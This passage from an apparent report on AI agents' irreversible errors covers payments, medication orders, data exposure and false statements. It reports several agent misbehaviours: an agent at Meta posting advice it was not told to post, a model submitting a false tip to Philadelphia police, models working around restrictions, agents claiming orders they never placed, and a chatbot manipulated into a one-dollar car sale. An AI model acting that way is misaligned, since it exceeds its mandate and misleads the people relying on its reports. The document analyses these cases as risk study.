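The average loss was about $10 million a minute, so a stop five minutes earlier would have saved roughly $50 million. The same arithmetic applies to a slower agent. Suppose the furniture maker's agent starts paying every invoice into the wrong account, at 30 invoices an hour averaging £2,000 each. If a clerk takes three hours to notice and stop it, the company will have paid out £180,000. Every payment would be far below the £50,000 approval limit, so the company would also need a limit on the total paid per hour or per day.

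### Citibank, Revlon and two years in court

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them almost $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. Staff had to change three settings in the payment software to keep the principal inside the bank, but they changed only one. One person entered the payment, another checked it and a third gave final approval, all under the same misunderstanding. Citibank noticed the mistake the next day.

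Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. In February 2021 a federal judge in New York ruled that they could keep it under the discharge-for-value rule, which lets a creditor keep money it is owed if it didn't know the payment was a mistake. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. The loan was not due until 2023, so the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment, and an unexplained early repayment by a struggling company should have prompted them to ask questions.

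Courts treated the $500 million as unrecoverable for 19 months, until the second ruling made it recoverable, although nothing about the transfer had changed. A risk assessment made in 2021 would reasonably have called the payment irreversible, and it would have been wrong.

Citibank also had advantages that most companies lack. It knew who had the money, the recipients were investment firms that could repay it, and the sum was large enough to justify two years of litigation. Revlon, the borrower, went bankrupt in June 2022, so a claim against it would have been a poor substitute. The furniture maker could easily spend more than £38,400 on a similar case, so its smaller loss would be harder to reverse in practice.

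### The agent that gave away its tokens

Confirmed cases of agents losing money through mistaken payments or trades are much rarer than confirmed deletions. The clearest public example is Lobstar Wilde, an experimental trading agent that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, created in February 2026. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Pash gave it a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, a social media account and the task of turning the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after Lobstar Wilde and gave the agent about 5% of the supply.

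On 22 February, a user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent all of its tokens, more than 52 million. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* reports Pash's explanation that a technical fault had reset the session and the agent had lost track of its state. Other observers suspected a misplaced decimal point. The user's pretext was doubtful, but the request was for far less than the agent sent, so the size of the transfer was the agent's error.

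The blockchain records the transfer publicly, so nobody disputes it, but the size of the loss is much less clear. DEXTools values the tokens at about $250,000, while Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values them at about $442,000 and reports that the recipient sold part of them for about $40,000. Selling 5% of a little-traded token at once would push down its price, so these valuations overstate what the agent could have earned. Pash had also paid nothing for the tokens.

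The Lobstar Wilde case shows that an agent can make a mistaken payment that only the recipient can reverse. It does not show serious harm, and it involved one person's experiment, not a company's payment system. There seems to be no equally well-documented case of an enterprise agent permanently losing money. This is only weakly reassuring, because customers notice when a deleted database stops a service, but a wrong payment may appear in the accounts as an ordinary bad debt, with no mention of the agent that made it.

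### What incident collections can support

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one of several collections of such cases, catalogues 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in real use. There was no attacker in 62 of those 72 cases (86%), so the record of actual harm consists mostly of agents' own mistakes. Most of the other 127 incidents were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and nearly all of these involved an adversary. Counting all 199 incidents together would therefore make attacks look like the main problem.

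*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates incidents that harmed somebody from those in which researchers only showed that harm was possible. It counts the Replit deletion as realised harm, but not a 2025 demonstration in which a crafted email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, examined more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases of damage relevant to companies. Of these, 188, or 55%, had no attacker. The gap between 55% and 86% probably reflects different rules about which cases to include, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of harm that comes from error.

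Cyera sells protection against the problem it counted, so it has a reason to count generously. The same concern applies to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. TechIntelPro reports that Token Security, which sells controls for agents, commissioned the work, and that the survey found 65% of enterprises had experienced incidents with AI agents. The figure depends heavily on what respondents counted as an incident, and it does not show how many incidents caused lasting harm.

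Individual entries can also be out of date. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor with AI-written summaries. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" but omits the recovery, which the AI Incident Database mentions. News reports can be unreliable too. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, repeats the allegation about the Swedish show as fact beneath a subheading that contains TV4's denial. A collection based on the article's body would include an agent failure that probably never happened.

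A larger problem is selection bias. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* started from 3,754 records in two public repositories, both of which depend on publicly reported cases. Careful screening removed 255 of the 950 candidates examined, but it could not add cases that companies kept quiet.

Suppose agents cause 1,000 deletions, of which 100, or 10%, are permanent. If 1% of the permanent losses and 5% of the recoveries become public, people will hear of one permanent loss and 45 recoveries, and permanent losses will seem to make up 2% of the total. If 10% of the permanent losses and 1% of the recoveries become public, they will hear of ten permanent losses and nine recoveries, and the share will seem to be 53%.

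The frequent recoveries among famous cases do not show that most deletions end well. It is unclear whether these cases overstate or understate how often data is lost for good, since a permanent loss makes a better story but a company facing lawsuits has good reason to hide one. Publicity may also help with recovery. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and a customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer for help.

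Incident collections can show that a type of failure happens, how it happened and a minimum number of cases. A company that wants a rate has to count its own agent's runs, and even a record with no losses doesn't rule out a substantial rate. If the furniture maker's agent makes 48,000 payments in a year without an irrecoverable loss, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/48,000 by the statistical rule of three, or one loss in 16,000 payments. At that rate, the company would expect three such losses a year.

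## Harm to health and physical safety

If an agent enters ten times the right dose in a patient's record, a pharmacist can correct the number in seconds, but this only helps if the patient hasn't yet taken the drug. Some injuries heal, and doctors can counter some drugs with an antidote if they act quickly. But nobody can restore a life or dead brain tissue, and few families would feel that money made up for the loss.

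### The time between an entry and its effect

PSNet, a patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a nurse who misread an order for the seizure drug phenytoin as 8,000 mg, ten times the right dose. The nurse collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines. The patient died several minutes after the infusion, and colleagues noticed the error only during the resuscitation.

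In another PSNet case, a pharmacist spotted an ambiguous phenytoin order after the patient had received one dose. The patient's blood level of phenytoin was high, but the patient had no symptoms. PSNet also describes an error that a mother had time to catch. A hospital recorded her toddler's weight as 25 kg instead of 25 lb (11.3 kg) and prescribed about twice the right amount of an antibiotic. The mother, a medical student, noticed the next evening, and the hospital cut the dose from 225 mg to 113 mg.

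None of these errors involved AI, but the same timing applies to an agent's error. Suppose a pharmacist reviews a ward's orders once every 24 hours and recognises every wrong dose. If the agent enters a wrong dose that is due in one hour, the chance that the pharmacist catches it in time is 1/24, or about 4%. If the dose is due in 12 hours, the chance is 50%.

### The path of a medication order

Suppose a hospital agent prepares an order for a patient with low potassium, and writes 400 milliequivalents, the usual unit for potassium, instead of 40. The order passes five points before it affects the patient:

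1. Draft: the agent looks up the laboratory result, calculates the dose and writes the order. Fixed rules or a second model can compare the order with the result.
2. Record: a doctor signs the order, and the ordering software displays a warning if the dose is unusually high.
3. Pharmacy: a pharmacist judges whether the drug and dose suit the patient.
4. Dispensing: a technician or a robot packs the drug and labels it with a bar code.
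5. Patient: a nurse scans the bar code before giving the drug, and the patient or a relative may question the dose.

Of these checks, only the doctor's and the pharmacist's can compare the order with the patient's needs. The robot and the bar-code scan compare the drug with the order, so they can catch a wrong package but not a wrong order. If the pharmacist misses the 400, the scan will show it to the nurse as correct.

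A hospital that let the agent place orders without a doctor's signature would therefore lose more than one check in five. The pharmacist would be the only professional left to judge the dose before it reached the ward.

### Thirty-eight and a half pills

In 2013, a University of California, San Francisco hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic pills instead of one. The hospital was not using an AI agent. Robert Wachter, its chief of hospital medicine, reconstructed the error in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

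Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that the overdose began when a pharmacist asked the doctor to correct her order to 160 mg, or one pill. She typed 160, but the software kept the unit from her original order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The boy weighed about 38.5 kg, so the order became 160 × 38.5, or 6,160 mg.

The software displayed an overdose warning. The doctor took it for another irrelevant alert and closed it (EyeWorld, 2017). Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts" (PSNet, *Alert Fatigue*, 2019). The advice was dangerous but understandable, since most such alerts are clinically unimportant. In one study of American veterans' clinics, clinicians received more than 100 a day.

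UCSF required a pharmacist to approve every order before it reached a nurse, according to O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, an extract from Wachter's book. This order came back to the pharmacy with a doctor's signature, passed the pharmacist's check, and went to a packing robot. On his blog, Rough Type, the technology writer Nicholas Carr quotes the pharmacist as saying the hospital had dropped the human check on the robot because the robot was so accurate.

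The dose seemed large to the nurse, who was working on an unfamiliar ward. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but scanned the bar code instead. The scan confirmed the dose. The boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before his procedure, so he swallowed them all. Staff discovered the error only when he complained of tingling and felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but recovered.

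Several controls had worked as designed. The pharmacist found a fault in the original order, the warning appeared, the robot packed what the order specified, and the scan matched the pills to the order. These controls still did not stop a wrong order that everyone after the doctor had reason to trust.

The boy recovered, so the harm was serious but not irreversible. Errors with other drugs can be fatal. Gupta (2026), a physician at Johns Hopkins, cites the death of a two-year-old in 2024 after a hospital missed a decimal point in a dose of potassium phosphate.

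Wachter nonetheless says in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that patients are far safer with computers than without them. AI may also make medication warnings more useful. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, a machine-learning system produced almost 100 times fewer medication alerts than the older rule-based one, and the alerts were five times more clinically relevant, according to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*. That system only warns clinicians and cannot place orders.

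### Agents tested on health records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested two models that looked up results and placed orders in a simulated hospital, using anonymised records from 100 real patients. One model passed the test's own grading in 48% of its runs and the other in 45%. A separate set of fixed rules flagged 25% of all 1,260 runs, most often for a missing laboratory check, an incorrect order, or a claim to have placed an order that did not exist. Both models were modest by late-2026 standards, and the simulated hospital never carried out the orders, so the 25% figure does not measure harm to patients.

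Ghafouri then tested how well other models catch such errors. She copied correct runs and planted one error in each copy, such as a wrong patient or a tenfold dose, which produced 416 faulty runs. Six models judged the faulty and the correct versions separately. Their score was

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged.

When the judges received only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. On errors that left the answer unchanged, they scored about 0, the same as a judge that flags every run. They scored 0.75 when they also received the agent's actions and the hospital system's responses. A hospital that has a second model check only an agent's final answer therefore gets almost no protection from such errors.

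The judges and the fixed rules missed different errors. The rules caught only 30% of errors where a dose or measurement had the wrong unit, the kind of mistake that caused the UCSF overdose, while a majority of the judges caught all of them. The rules caught every skipped laboratory check, and the judges missed a few. Together, they caught 97% of all planted errors, compared with 71% for the rules alone and 87% for the judges alone.

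Twelve of the planted errors, including nine tenfold overdoses, could have caused permanent harm or death. When given the full record, five judges caught all nine overdoses. MedGemma, the only judge with special medical training, missed four. The severity ratings came from fixed rules, and no clinician reviewed them.

Even the best judge could add to alert fatigue. If 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, only 25% of that judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% did, 63% of the warnings would be correct.

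The tasks in that study were short. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 100 longer tasks, adapted from real cases in which a Stanford family doctor or other generalist had consulted a specialist. A typical task took 27 tool calls, and the agent had to find the relevant records, decide what to do, place the orders and write a note. GPT-5.5, the best model, completed 46% of the tasks at the first attempt, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 28%.

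If every task had the same 46% chance of success each time, the model would have completed only about 10% of them (0.46^3) in all three attempts. It must therefore have passed some tasks and failed others fairly consistently. This consistency would help a hospital decide which tasks to give an agent.

One missing element was enough to fail a task, so many failures were probably harmless. The two models the researchers compared most closely rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. They more often left out a detail such as a dose, a plan for monitoring the patient or a safety warning. Developers have released stronger models since that test, so current failure rates are probably lower.

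### The referral nobody sent

When agents in PhysicianBench failed to carry out an action, it was mainly because they wrote the correct action in their notes but never created the order. For example, an agent might write "referred to dermatology for a suspicious mole" but never send the referral. A doctor reading the note would see the correct plan, while the patient would be waiting for an appointment that nobody had requested. If the mole is cancerous, a curable cancer may become incurable over several months of delay.

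The checks by the pharmacist, the robot and the scanner begin only when a medication order arrives, so they can't catch a missing one. The omission may be correctable for months, but nothing prompts anyone to look for it.

An agent can also omit a drug at an earlier stage, when it compiles a patient's medication list. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), a study of models that compile these lists from health records, found that the models left out drugs more often than they invented them, whatever the model or data format. In *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), agents consistently failed to follow the link from a prescription to the separate record that held the drug's name. A doctor who relied on an incomplete medication list could prescribe a drug that interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes.

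The largest study of such omissions, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), tested AI systems as advisers, not as agents that place orders. It used 100 cases from ten specialties and 1,000 variants of them. Three doctors rated every plausible action on a nine-point scale, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Following a model's advice and doing nothing else could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. The grading was strict, because the researchers often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it.

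A hospital can look for omissions by comparing the actions in each note with the orders in the system. Ghafouri's fixed rules caught all 60 planted cases in which the agent reported an order it had not placed, while a majority of the judges caught 90%. If the hospital ran this comparison every night, a missing referral would delay the patient's care by a day instead of months.

### Doctors with and without AI help

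Keeping AI out can also cause harm if patients go without care as a result. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than from following any of the models. A patient who can't see a specialist for months may be better off with imperfect AI advice than with none.

The same researchers ran a randomised study in which 101 American doctors each wrote treatment plans for six cases. Doctors wrote better plans when they could use GPT-5.4, or any tool they liked, than when they worked without AI. The gain was modest, partly because the doctors left out many good recommendations the model had made. Their assisted plans still scored below those of leading models working alone.

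That result favours using AI in medicine, but the study measured written plans, not patient outcomes. The doctors could also reject bad advice, whereas nobody is there to reject bad orders when an agent places them itself. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), a model trained to answer questions from health records was right 77% of the time, which the researchers judged well below what autonomous clinical use would require.

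Companies' own comparisons deserve more caution. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Doximity found many dosing errors in general-purpose models, but Doximity was also promoting its own dose-checking tool.

### Machines, buildings and vehicles

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumps, furnaces and power grids. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the first of its four principles is to understand the particular risks that AI brings to such systems. New Zealand's NCSC, which co-wrote the guidance, expects AI to improve efficiency and decisions but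 warns that it needs careful management to keep the equipment safe and reliable.

In a laboratory, as in medicine, a check can prevent harm only if it happens in time. Suppose an agent sets a heater wrongly, and the liquid in a vessel warms from 80°C by 2°C a minute. After 20 minutes it reaches 120°C, and the vessel may burst. A technician who looks in once an hour has a one in three chance of visiting within those 20 minutes.

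A hardware interlock, a physical device that prevents a dangerous state whatever the control software commands, removes the dependence on the technician. In the laboratory, a heat-sensitive switch wired into the heater's power supply could cut the current at 110°C, after 15 minutes, regardless of the agent's commands. The same principle prevents a lift from moving with its doors open.

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner explained in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that the manufacturer had relied on software alone for protections that an earlier model, the Therac-20, also had in hardware. The Therac-20's software contained a similar fault, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries by blowing a fuse.

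An interlock can respond only to something physical, such as heat, pressure or an open door. It would not have helped with the factory agent that reported excellent quality at a bonding station despite having no data, because the danger was that weak parts would leave the factory. Medicine has some physical safeguards, such as connectors shaped so that a feeding tube does not fit an intravenous line, but a connector cannot detect a tenfold dose.

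An interlock also needs a safe state to fall back on. Cutting the power makes a heater safe, but it may kill a patient on a ventilator or endanger people in a car on a motorway. Some protective systems are programmable, so a company should check that its agent's credentials don't allow it to change their settings.

People can also switch off an independent safeguard. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. US investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and that the safety driver was not watching the road. Uber's software was not an AI agent in the sense used here, but a company that adds an agent to existing equipment could disable a safeguard for the same reason,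 to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

### Whether an agent's error has injured anyone

There appears to be no public case in which investigators have traced an injury or death to an enterprise AI agent's error. This is evidence that such agents do not often cause obvious harm, because some cases would probably have come to light if they did.

It is much weaker evidence against rare or hidden harm. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, expanded its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). If a doctor signs an agent's wrong order, the hospital may record the mistake as the doctor's. If an agent fails to send a referral, the patient's later illness may look like bad luck. Even the UCSF overdose might have remained obscure if a senior doctor at the hospital had not written a book about it.

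Agents may also have had few opportunities to cause such harm. KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI's Lack of Guardrails?* (2026) describes AI systems used in hospital billing and scheduling, and increasingly in decisions about patients, but does not report how many orders agents place without a person's approval.

The separate steps that could lead from an agent's error to a patient's death are better documented than the full sequence. Agents have written incorrect orders in tests, hospital staff have let a wrong order through several working checks, and wrong doses have killed patients. If an agent's error led to a death this way, the only new part would be that an agent made the original error.

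## Disclosed secrets and damaged reputations

Suppose the furniture maker's agent mixes up its two suppliers again, and this time emails Harlow Packaging's confidential price list to Harlow Packing, a competitor. Harlow Packing may agree to delete the email, but if its sales manager has already read the prices, she can still use what she remembers in her next bid.

### Exposure and disclosure

Exposure means that an unauthorized person could have seen information, and it becomes disclosure if one did. An exposure can end without lasting harm if the company closes the access in time.

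Suppose unauthorised people open an exposed folder at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that nobody has opened it after t hours is e^(−t/10), which is 82% after two hours and less than 1% after two days. The company needs an access log to find out whether anyone opened it. Under American health privacy rules, a hospital that has exposed patient records must presume a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. One factor it must weigh is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the records.

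Removing leaked information within hours can be too late if the wrong people have already seen it. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published a spreadsheet with the surnames, initials and workplaces of about 9,500 officers and staff. No AI was involved. The file was online for less than three hours, but the chief constable later said that dissident republicans, who have attacked officers, had obtained the information. Removing the file could not restore secrecy for officers who had hidden their job from neighbours.

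Disclosure is irreversible, but the harm from it depends on whether the information stays useful and who has it. A company can replace a leaked password or access key within minutes, which makes the old one useless, but it cannot replace a patient's diagnosis, and an employee can change a home address only by moving. A confidentiality agreement or a court order may stop a competitor from using leaked prices, though it is hard to prove that a low bid relied on them.

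### Two hours at Meta

In March 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that an AI agent at Meta had caused an internal data exposure, which Meta confirmed. The error needed two employees and an agent:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
2. A colleague used an in-house agent to analyse the question.
3. The agent posted an answer on the forum, although the colleague had not told it to.
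4. The first employee followed the advice, which was wrong.
5. The change opened a large amount of sensitive company and user data to engineers who had no permission to see it.

The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta gave it the second-highest rating on its severity scale. Accounts differ slightly on how it began. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, describes a routine query to the agent itself, while NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that the agent posted without the engineer's permission. Both articles and The Guardian (2026) report that an employee carried out the agent's solution.

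The agent posted a message it should have held back, and an employee then changed who could see the data. "Rogue" is therefore a misleading word for the agent, although OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary, uses it too. Tighter limits on the agent's access to data would not have prevented the exposure, because the employee needed only their own access to make the change.

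The employee might have stopped the cascade by questioning the advice, but people often ask for help on a forum because they can't judge the answer themselves. Requiring the colleague to approve the post would have helped only if the colleague had spotted the mistake.

Meta's spokesperson pointed out, according to The Guardian, that a human could also have given bad advice. This suggests checking the change itself, whoever proposed it. Before a change to access rights takes effect, software could list the people who would gain access and prompt a second engineer to confirm the change if the list is unexpectedly long. But an agent may give bad advice more often than a colleague, because it can answer far more questions a day.

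The spokesperson also said that "no user data was mishandled". Meta is an interested party, and the statement doesn't rule out that an unauthorised engineer opened some of the data without misusing it. Anyone who did would have been a Meta employee, whom the company could identify and instruct, unlike the readers of the Northern Irish spreadsheet. The incident shows that an agent's error can lead a person to expose sensitive data, but there is no public evidence that this exposure caused irreversible harm.

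### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An agent can also harm people by making false statements. In a test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" on the tip form, although it had no such information.

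Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the submission as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records.

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic informed the police on 7 October according to Fortune, or a day later according to Landymore. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster reporting would have shortened the delay by little more than a week.

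Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police objected that their own safeguards had limited the impact, and that it was no less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide.

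Both judgements can be right. The tip did little harm, but it was the recipient's filter that stopped it, and Anthropic could not have counted on that. If the tip had passed the filter, a detective might have spent days on it or told the victim's family about a new lead. Correcting the police file later would not have spared the family the false hope. The model's sentence accused nobody, but a tip that named a suspect could have done much more damage.

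The model was running in a test, not in ordinary enterprise use, but agents that fill in web forms for customers or staff can submit false statements in the same way. A company could make its agent stop before submitting any form addressed to the police, a court or a regulator. It could also have somebody review each day's submissions, which would reduce a 72-day delay to one day if the reviewer recognised the problem.

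Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It attributes most of the reported cases to persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The tip does not obviously fit that description, because the model seems to have met no restriction and to have treated a real form as an exercise. Training against persistence might therefore not prevent this kind of error.

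### False promises to customers

When an agent tells a customer something false, the company can often make the statement true by honouring it, a remedy that does not exist for a leaked secret.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

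The airline refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its rules, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The chatbot answered questions but took no actions, so it was not an agent in the sense used here.

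A closer case involved Cursor, whose coding tool later deleted the PocketOS database. In April 2025, a fault was logging customers out when they switched computers. An AI support agent called Sam told people who complained that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but Cursor had no such policy. Some customers cancelled and said so publicly before a co-founder apologised, refunded the customer who had first reported the reply, and promised to label AI-written support emails. The case does not appear to have reached a court.

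Neither false statement caused a loss that money could not cover, but a customer who relies on a false answer can suffer worse effects. Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly confirms that a family's health cover has started, and the family travels abroad, where a hospital refuses to treat their child without valid insurance. The insurer can honour the promise and guarantee the bill if it learns of this in time. But its staff may not know there is a promise to honour if the agent has also recorded the cover as active, much as models in the simulated companies often reported changes that had never gone through.

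Customers sometimes deliberately get a chatbot to make a false promise, which is closer to an attack than to an error. In December 2023, a man instructed a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to agree to sell him an SUV for one dollar. The dealer did not hand over the car.

### Harm to the company and harm to the person

A leak or a false statement can harm both the company's reputation and the people it concerns, but one harm may be larger or last longer than the other. The British Post Office is an extreme example. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, mostly of theft or false accounting, based on figures from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. Horizon was not AI, and the Post Office kept defending it after evidence of faults emerged, so the case involved much more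 than an uncorrected error.

The Post Office is still in business. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024, and the government has offered those affected hundreds of thousands of pounds each. This restored their legal status and compensated for some of their losses, but it could not return the years they had spent in prison or shunned by neighbours. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

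*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied how British companies' share prices responded when regulators announced penalties for misconduct. On average, the companies lost almost nine times the amount of the fine in market value, and the paper attributed the excess to lost reputation. Share prices fell only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not when it had harmed outsiders.

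A company that judges reputational risk by its own sales or share price may therefore overlook the people its agent can hurt most. The family of a murder victim in Philadelphia are not customers of the company whose model sent the tip. Someone whom a company's agent wrongly reports for fraud may not be a customer either.

### How long a damaged reputation lasts

Most of the evidence suggests that companies can recover from a damaged reputation. In *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006), Acquisti, Friedman and Telang found that a company's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when the public learned that it had exposed personal data. The effect grew slightly the next day and then faded until the researchers could no longer distinguish it from ordinary price movements. Cursor also recovered quickly. Two months after its AI support agent invented a policy, investors valued its parent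 company at $9.9 billion.

Other studies found larger effects. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) reported that attacks that stole customers' financial data reduced share prices by about 1%, and that sales then grew more slowly at large companies and retailers. Those cases involved attackers, and customers may judge an honest mistake less harshly, or more harshly if it looks careless.

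Share prices are also a poor measure of how long reputational damage lasts. Investors try to price in all future losses as soon as they hear the news, so a one-day fall may reflect years of lost sales, and a later rise may have nothing to do with the incident. The studies mostly cover large listed companies, which have the money to wait for a recovery.

A smaller company may not survive long enough to recover. Suppose the furniture maker, with sales of £1 million a month, loses 30% of them after a scandal, and half of the remaining gap closes every six months. The total loss of sales is

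0.3 × £1 million × 6/ln 2, or about £2.6 million.

If 40% of each sale normally goes towards rent, salaries and other fixed costs, the company will be about £1.04 million short in total. If it was only breaking even before the scandal and has £500,000 in reserve, it will run out of money in just under six months, even though its customers were returning.

Something similar happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, though after a criminal case rather than an honest mistake. A jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, and clients left. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had given up auditing and lost almost all its staff, and the ruling did not restore its business.

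Correcting a false accusation helps the person accused but does not always remove its whole effect. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Emily Thorson gave participants a false, negative report about a fictional politician and corrected it immediately. They accepted the correction, yet still thought less of the politician than people who had never received the report. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* and found that, on average, misinformation still had a small effect after it was corrected.

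Those participants all received the correction. Outside a laboratory, an employer who rejected a job applicant because of a false fraud report may never hear that the report was wrong, and the applicant may never learn why they were rejected. A company can reach such people only if it has recorded who received its agent's statement and whether they passed it on.

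## Why several controls can fail at once

The 38½ pills at UCSF got past a warning, a pharmacist, a robot and a bar-code scan. The payment to Harlow Packing gets past an instruction, an automated check and a monitoring system. Controls often share a weakness, so a single fault can defeat several of them. If each control failed independently, either sequence of failures would be extremely unlikely.

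### Layers with holes

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares the defences of a hazardous system to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, such as an alarm, a procedure or a person who checks the work, and each has holes that open, close and move over time. If a hazard gets through one slice, the next usually stops it. Harm follows only when the holes in all the slices briefly line up.

Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and may lie dormant for years. In the furniture maker's case, the agent's choice of the wrong Harlow corresponds to an active failure, and the company's decision to let the agent pay up to £50,000 without approval is a latent condition. Reason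 advises looking for latent conditions because people can find and repair them before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next mistake is hard to foresee. If the furniture maker responded to the lost £38,400 only by buying a better model, the agent could still pay up to £50,000 without approval.

Measures that reduce the consequences of an error also count as slices in the Swiss cheese model, so a backup or a cancellation period is as much a slice as an approval prompt. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) reports a survey of 85 safety professionals who said they knew the model well, of whom only 14 recognised such measures as slices.

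Several controls can fail for one shared reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the American patient-safety agency, gives the example of three checks that prevent surgeons from operating on the wrong side of the body. In an emergency, a hurried team may skip or botch all three. The image of separate cheese slices can also give the false impression that the holes in them are unrelated.

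### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

Suppose three controls each miss 10% of errors. If they fail independently, all three miss the same error 0.1% of the time (0.1^3), so about one in 1,000 wrong payments would get through.

The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in 1975, adds a shared cause. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, it is perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits each layer's miss rate q into two parts. A share β of the misses has a cause that defeats every layer at once, and the rest are independent. With n layers, the chance that all of them miss an error is about

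βq + ((1 − β)q)^n.

If q is 10%, β is 0.1 and there are three layers, the probability that all three miss an error is 0.01 + 0.09^3, or 1.07%. About 11 of the 1,000 wrong payments now get through, even though each layer still catches 90% of them and nine-tenths of its misses are independent.

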